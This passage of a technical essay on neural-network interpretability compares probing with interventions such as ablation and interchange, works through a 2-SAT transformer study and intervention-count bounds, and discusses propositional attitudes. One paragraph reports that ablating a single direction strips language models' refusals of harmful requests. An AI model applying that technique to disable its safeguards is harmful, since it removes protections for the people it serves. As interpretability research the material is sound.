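| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

You can tell without error whether x3 is 1 by thresholding either hidden neuron at 2. The network depends on both neurons, but the subtraction cancels x3, so the proposition "x3 is 1" has no effect on the output.

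*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports similar cases in trained vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show which activations affect the answer.

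*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used probes to find task information in networks that solve puzzles such as mazes. Removing the directions the probes found either had weak effects or did about as much damage as removing random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe relies on with the features the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Some decodable features do affect behaviour, but the probe's weights alone aren't enough to identify them.

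### From new data to interchange

The weakest useful test is to apply the reading to new kinds of input. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that seemed to detect whether a language model represented a sentence as true. The training sentences contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. This result is enough to reject the label "true". But passing such a test supports only the tracking claim, since the reading "x3 is 1" would work on any new input to the XOR network.

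Ablation removes a neuron's information by fixing its activation at a constant, usually 0 or its average. If the network's answers change, it depended on something the neuron carried, though not necessarily on the proposition in the reading. If they don't change, another neuron may carry the same information. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* warns that such a copy can hide the effect of an intervention. The choice of constant can also affect the result, because a tanh neuron that is nearly always close to −1 or +1 rarely has an activation of 0, and the next layer may respond to that value in an unusual way.

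Setting a neuron to its opposite value is a stronger test because the reading then predicts a particular new answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an experiment of this kind on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers used a probe to find the activity pattern for a black tile on square e4 and changed it to the pattern for a white tile. The network then made moves that suited a white tile there better than a black one. General damage to the network is unlikely to have that effect.

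Interchange takes the replacement activation from a second input, called the donor. The network produced this activation, so the observer doesn't have to guess a realistic value. The answer should then follow from the mixture of the two inputs' propositions.

The bar network with four possible answers is a good candidate, because two of its neurons are enough to deduce the answer. At +1, neuron 1 means "overlapping or green in red" and neuron 25 means "disjoint or green in red". At −1, each means that one of the other two answers holds. Belfiore and colleagues compared output weights with deductions but didn't try an interchange. It would work like this:

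| Original picture | Donor picture | Neuron copied | Neurons 1 and 25 afterwards | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green in red (+1, +1) | red in green (−1, −1) | 25 | +1, −1 | overlapping |
| green in red (+1, +1) | red in green (−1, −1) | 1 | −1, +1 | disjoint |
| green in red (+1, +1) | disjoint (−1, +1) | 25 | +1, +1 | green in red |
| disjoint (−1, +1) | overlapping (+1, −1) | 1 | +1, +1 | green in red |

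For the top row, the reading predicts "overlapping", which is wrong for both pictures. If the network keeps answering "green in red", its answer doesn't depend on neuron 25 in the way the reading requires. If it switches to "red in green", neuron 25 carries more of the donor's answer than the reading allows. Either result would refute the claim that the network deduces its answer from these two neurons.

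The row with a disjoint donor tests the rounding. Neuron 25 has the same reading in both pictures, so copying its activation should not change the answer. If the answer does change, the network uses information in the exact activation that the two-valued reading discards.

Many of the layer's 23 other neurons carry similar propositions, so if copying neuron 25 has no effect, the observer should copy together all the neurons that carry its proposition. If the answer still doesn't match the deduction, the reading fails for the whole group.

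### States the network never reaches

An intervention can combine activations that no input would produce together. In the XOR network with the extra input, copying only h2 from (1, 0, 1) into the run on (1, 0, 0) makes the hidden activations 1 and 3. Their difference falls to −2, and the output changes from 1 to 0. On real inputs, x3 always changes both neurons by the same amount, and copying both leaves the output at 1. An observer who copied only h2 might therefore wrongly conclude that the network uses x3.

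A logical reading can warn the observer about some of these states. In the pointing example, neurons I, II and III can all be at +1 for a movement of the eye alone (E). The observer copies activations from a movement of the eye and hand together (EH), which fixes neurons I and III at −1:

- Copying I alone gives (−1, +1, +1), which still means E, so the answer shouldn't change.
- Copying III alone gives (+1, +1, −1), a contradiction, so the reading makes no prediction.
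- Copying both gives (−1, +1, −1), which means EH, so the answer should change to EH.

The network still produces an answer in the contradictory state, but that answer isn't evidence for or against the reading. States without a contradiction can also be unrealistic, because the rest of the layer keeps its activations from the original input. The observer can check whether any real input gives a similar pattern across the whole layer.

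Interchange is also poor at distinguishing explanations that differ only in how they label the values. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* discusses a node that computes 1/x. An explanation in which the node holds x passes every interchange, because x and 1/x distinguish exactly the same inputs. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible enough maps can pass even on untrained networks, so the observer has to fix the cuts and labels in advance.

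### A transformer that checks logical formulas

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* tests a reading of thresholded neurons more thoroughly than any of the logical-cell experiments. The network is a small transformer with two blocks, each consisting of an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It receives a formula such as

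(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2),

but with ten clauses and up to five variables. It has to say whether the formula is satisfiable, a problem called 2-SAT because each clause has two parts. The researchers generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, labelled them with a SAT solver, and trained the network on 60% of them. It reached an accuracy of 99.76% on the rest.

The attention in the first block mostly stays within a clause, so the researchers read this block as a parser that turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, only 34 of the 512 neurons have a significant effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Five variables have 2^5 = 32 possible assignments, so the network could try them all. The researchers found that the neurons do roughly this, and that each tends to activate when the formula is true under certain assignments.

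They counted an activation above 0.5 as on and compared two kinds of reading. The simpler kind joins assignments with "or". The other is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about whether the formula is true under particular assignments. In the table, TFFFF means that x0 is true and x1 to x4 are false.

| Neuron | "Or" reading: on if the formula is | Decision tree: on if the formula is |
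|---|---|---|
| 10 | true under TFFFF, TFTFF or TTFFF | true under TFFFF |
| 36 | true under TTFFF | true under TTFFF and false under FTFTF |
| 317 | true under TFFFT | true under TFFFT |

The last step of the reading is an OR: the answer is "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is on.

The researchers then checked the reading against four conditions, which they call axioms. Each must hold for all but a small share of inputs:

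1. **Prefix equivalence:** working out the propositions from the input with the reading's own rules gives the same result as reading them from the network's activations.
2. **Component equivalence:** the same is true of one step, starting from the propositions read from the previous layer. This is the condition that Belfiore and Bennequin wrote down for neighbouring layers.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** the network gives the same answer when the reading replaces all its layers up to some point. The reading's propositions become activations again, and the remaining layers run as usual.
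4. **Component replaceability:** the network gives the same answer when the reading replaces only one step.

The two equivalence axioms compare recordings with deductions. The replaceability axioms are interventions. These are the shares of formulas that violated each axiom, given as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

| Axiom | Clauses | Neurons, "or" readings | Neurons, decision trees |
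|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The clauses matched on every test formula, counting "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause. The neurons matched much less often, but one wrong neuron out of 34 makes the whole formula a mismatch. If the neurons erred independently and at the same rate, an error rate of 0.6% per neuron would be enough to cause a mismatch on 18.2% of formulas.

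The complete "or" reading, from the text of the formula to the answer, disagreed with the network on at most 0.29% of formulas. This is little evidence about the neurons, because the "or" readings together cover all 32 assignments and so always give the correct answer. Any correct SAT solver would agree with such an accurate network about as often. The decision trees describe the neurons better than the "or" readings do, although they match the answers less well. Much of that difference is probably because no tree outputs "on" for a formula that is true only under TFTFF or only under TTTFT.

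The final OR provides better evidence. The researchers took the network's real activations, counted each of the 34 neurons as on or off, and deduced the answer from those values. This matched the network's answer on at least 99.57% of formulas, so the thresholded neurons are very nearly sufficient to determine it.

### Neurons that stay below the expected level

The replacement results depend on amplifying the neurons' activations. The reading counts a neuron as on above 0.5, but the researchers replaced "on" with an activation of 2, the level at which one neuron can almost determine the answer by itself. Real activations are often lower; neuron 10, for example, averages only about 1.5 for formulas that are true under TFFFF. Without the amplification, replacing the neurons with their readings changed up to 24.9% of answers for the decision trees and 13.5% for the "or" readings.

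The weights show why. The rest of the second block lowers the score for "satisfiable" by up to 6 points. At the smallest weight, 2.9, the neurons contribute:

| Active neurons | Activation of each | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7.25 |

A neuron at 0.5 counts as on in the reading but may be far too weak to change the network's answer. The researchers suggest that the network sometimes needs moderate activations in several neurons, which would explain why many assignments have more than one neuron. The network uses these 34 neurons, since hardly anything else can raise the score. But its last step adds up their strengths, and the OR works as an approximation of this step because the total is usually high enough when the formula is satisfiable.

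The study replaced all 34 neurons together, so it doesn't show whether the network uses each one according to its reading. An observer could test neuron 317, the only one whose "or" reading includes TFFFT. If a formula is true under TFFFT and no other assignment, switching this neuron off should change the answer to "unsatisfiable". If the answer stays the same, other neurons must be responding to the formula in ways their readings leave out.

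The researchers also showed why a reading needs checking from the input onwards. They replaced 1% of the clauses in their own reading with random ones. The results of the component checks on later steps didn't change, because each check starts from the network's real state. The prefix checks detected the damage, with disagreement with the network's final answer rising from 1.28% to 3.15% for the decision trees.

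The paper also tests an earlier explanation of how a transformer uses sines and cosines to add numbers modulo 113. When the researchers rounded an intermediate result to one decimal place, the explanation failed the equivalence axioms completely. It passed when they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. The explanation therefore captures the differences that affect the answer but not the exact activations.

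### How many interventions a claim needs

A network can pass an interchange test by chance if the observer tries only a few inputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculate how many interventions a claim needs. They consider every mechanism for which the claim would be false and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real network. The distance to this nearest falsifying mechanism, D*, is the average amount of evidence that one intervention provides against it. To limit the risk of asserting a false claim to α, the observer needs on average at least

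ln(1/α) / D*

interventions. If D* is 0, no number is enough.

Take the claim that an interchange succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the true success rate is p, then D* = p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1). With α = 0.05, this gives:

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |

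Halving the gap from two points to one roughly quadruples the cost.

In one of the paper's experiments, which comes close to a logical reading, he and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden neurons to say whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose a network has read 100, the donor sequence is 110, and both continue with 100. The full original sequence, 100100, has two 1s, and the full donor sequence, 110100, has three. If the neurons whose values are copied from the donor after the first three digits carry "the number of 1s so far is odd", the network's answer should change from "even" to "odd". All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of neurons that passed more than 90% of such tests had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

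He and colleagues also audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. The claims had the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry the answer", where attention heads are the separate units within an attention layer. They registered each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected it to need, then ran interventions until the evidence was strong enough. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range.

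The usual method measures success rates on a fixed set of prompts and accepts a claim if any group of heads exceeds the threshold. This favours groups that happen to do well on those prompts. In six versions of GPT-2, the method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 audits. An observer who tries many pairs of neurons and reports the best one faces the same risk.

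More data doesn't help if the observer isn't recording the right variables. He and colleagues simulated networks of four noisy on/off units and left one unit unrecorded. They wanted to measure integrated information, which one theory of consciousness uses to quantify how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Networks whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical recordings. In one case, any valid 95% interval had to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, which is 84% of the largest value a four-unit network can have. In networks with several hidden units, intervening on one hidden unit could reveal differences that didn't appear in recordings of any length.

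These results concern which components carry a variable. A certificate that three heads carry the answer doesn't establish what propositions their activations express or whether the answer follows from them. But the method requires only a series of successes and failures, so an observer could apply it to a logical reading by counting an interchange as successful when the network's answer matches the deduction.

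### Carrying a proposition and believing it

He and colleagues also looked for directions that control whether language models refuse harmful requests. In five models, removing one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding the direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The models clearly depend on these directions, but the results don't show whether a direction represents "this request is harmful" or the intention to refuse.

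Chalmers separates a proposition from the attitude a system takes towards it. A logical reading identifies only the proposition. A person can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or suppose that it will rain to work out what would follow. The proposition is the same each time, but each attitude leads to different behaviour. Chalmers points out that, in AI safety, a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

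An observer of the 2-SAT network could easily confuse the two. Neuron 10 responds to whether the formula is true when x0 is true and the other variables are false, but that doesn't mean the network treats x0 as true. Other neurons check assignments in which x0 is false, and several neurons can be on for the same formula. The assignments are more like suppositions, and a neuron carries the result of trying one out.

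According to Chalmers, theories of what a mental state represents usually appeal to information (what causes the state), use (what the state causes) or both. Probes test for information, and interventions test for use. Passing both kinds of test is good evidence that a state represents a proposition, but the observer still has to find out what role the state plays.

Chalmers avoids the controversy over whether machines can have beliefs by introducing generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat can have them because it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. By this standard, a neuron that tracks a proposition and has the right effects could count as part of a model of the world. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that lists a system's attitudes over time. Probes have limited use for this because they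 need a separate label for each proposition and don't obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling a representation in a language model belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about facts the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it treats related sentences consistently, so that a sentence and its negation don't both come out true.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
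- **Use:** the model relies on it as one relies on a belief when deciding what to output.

All four come in degrees. They concern a general way of marking sentences as true or false, whereas a logical reading usually gives each neuron its own proposition. Neuron 317 can do well on accuracy and perhaps on use, but it falls well short of uniformity, because its activation would not help an observer decode whether the network represents some other sentence as true.

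Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. This rules out the easiest label for any neuron, "this input switches the neuron on", because that label is true whenever the neuron is on. "This formula is true under TFFFT" meets the condition, because neuron 317 can come on when the formula is false under that assignment.

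Use is the hardest standard to test. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an intervention makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper. This assumes the model's goal is to help. A model whose goal was to get the person wet would use the same belief to give the opposite advice, so an observer needs to know something about a model's goals to infer its beliefs from an intervention.
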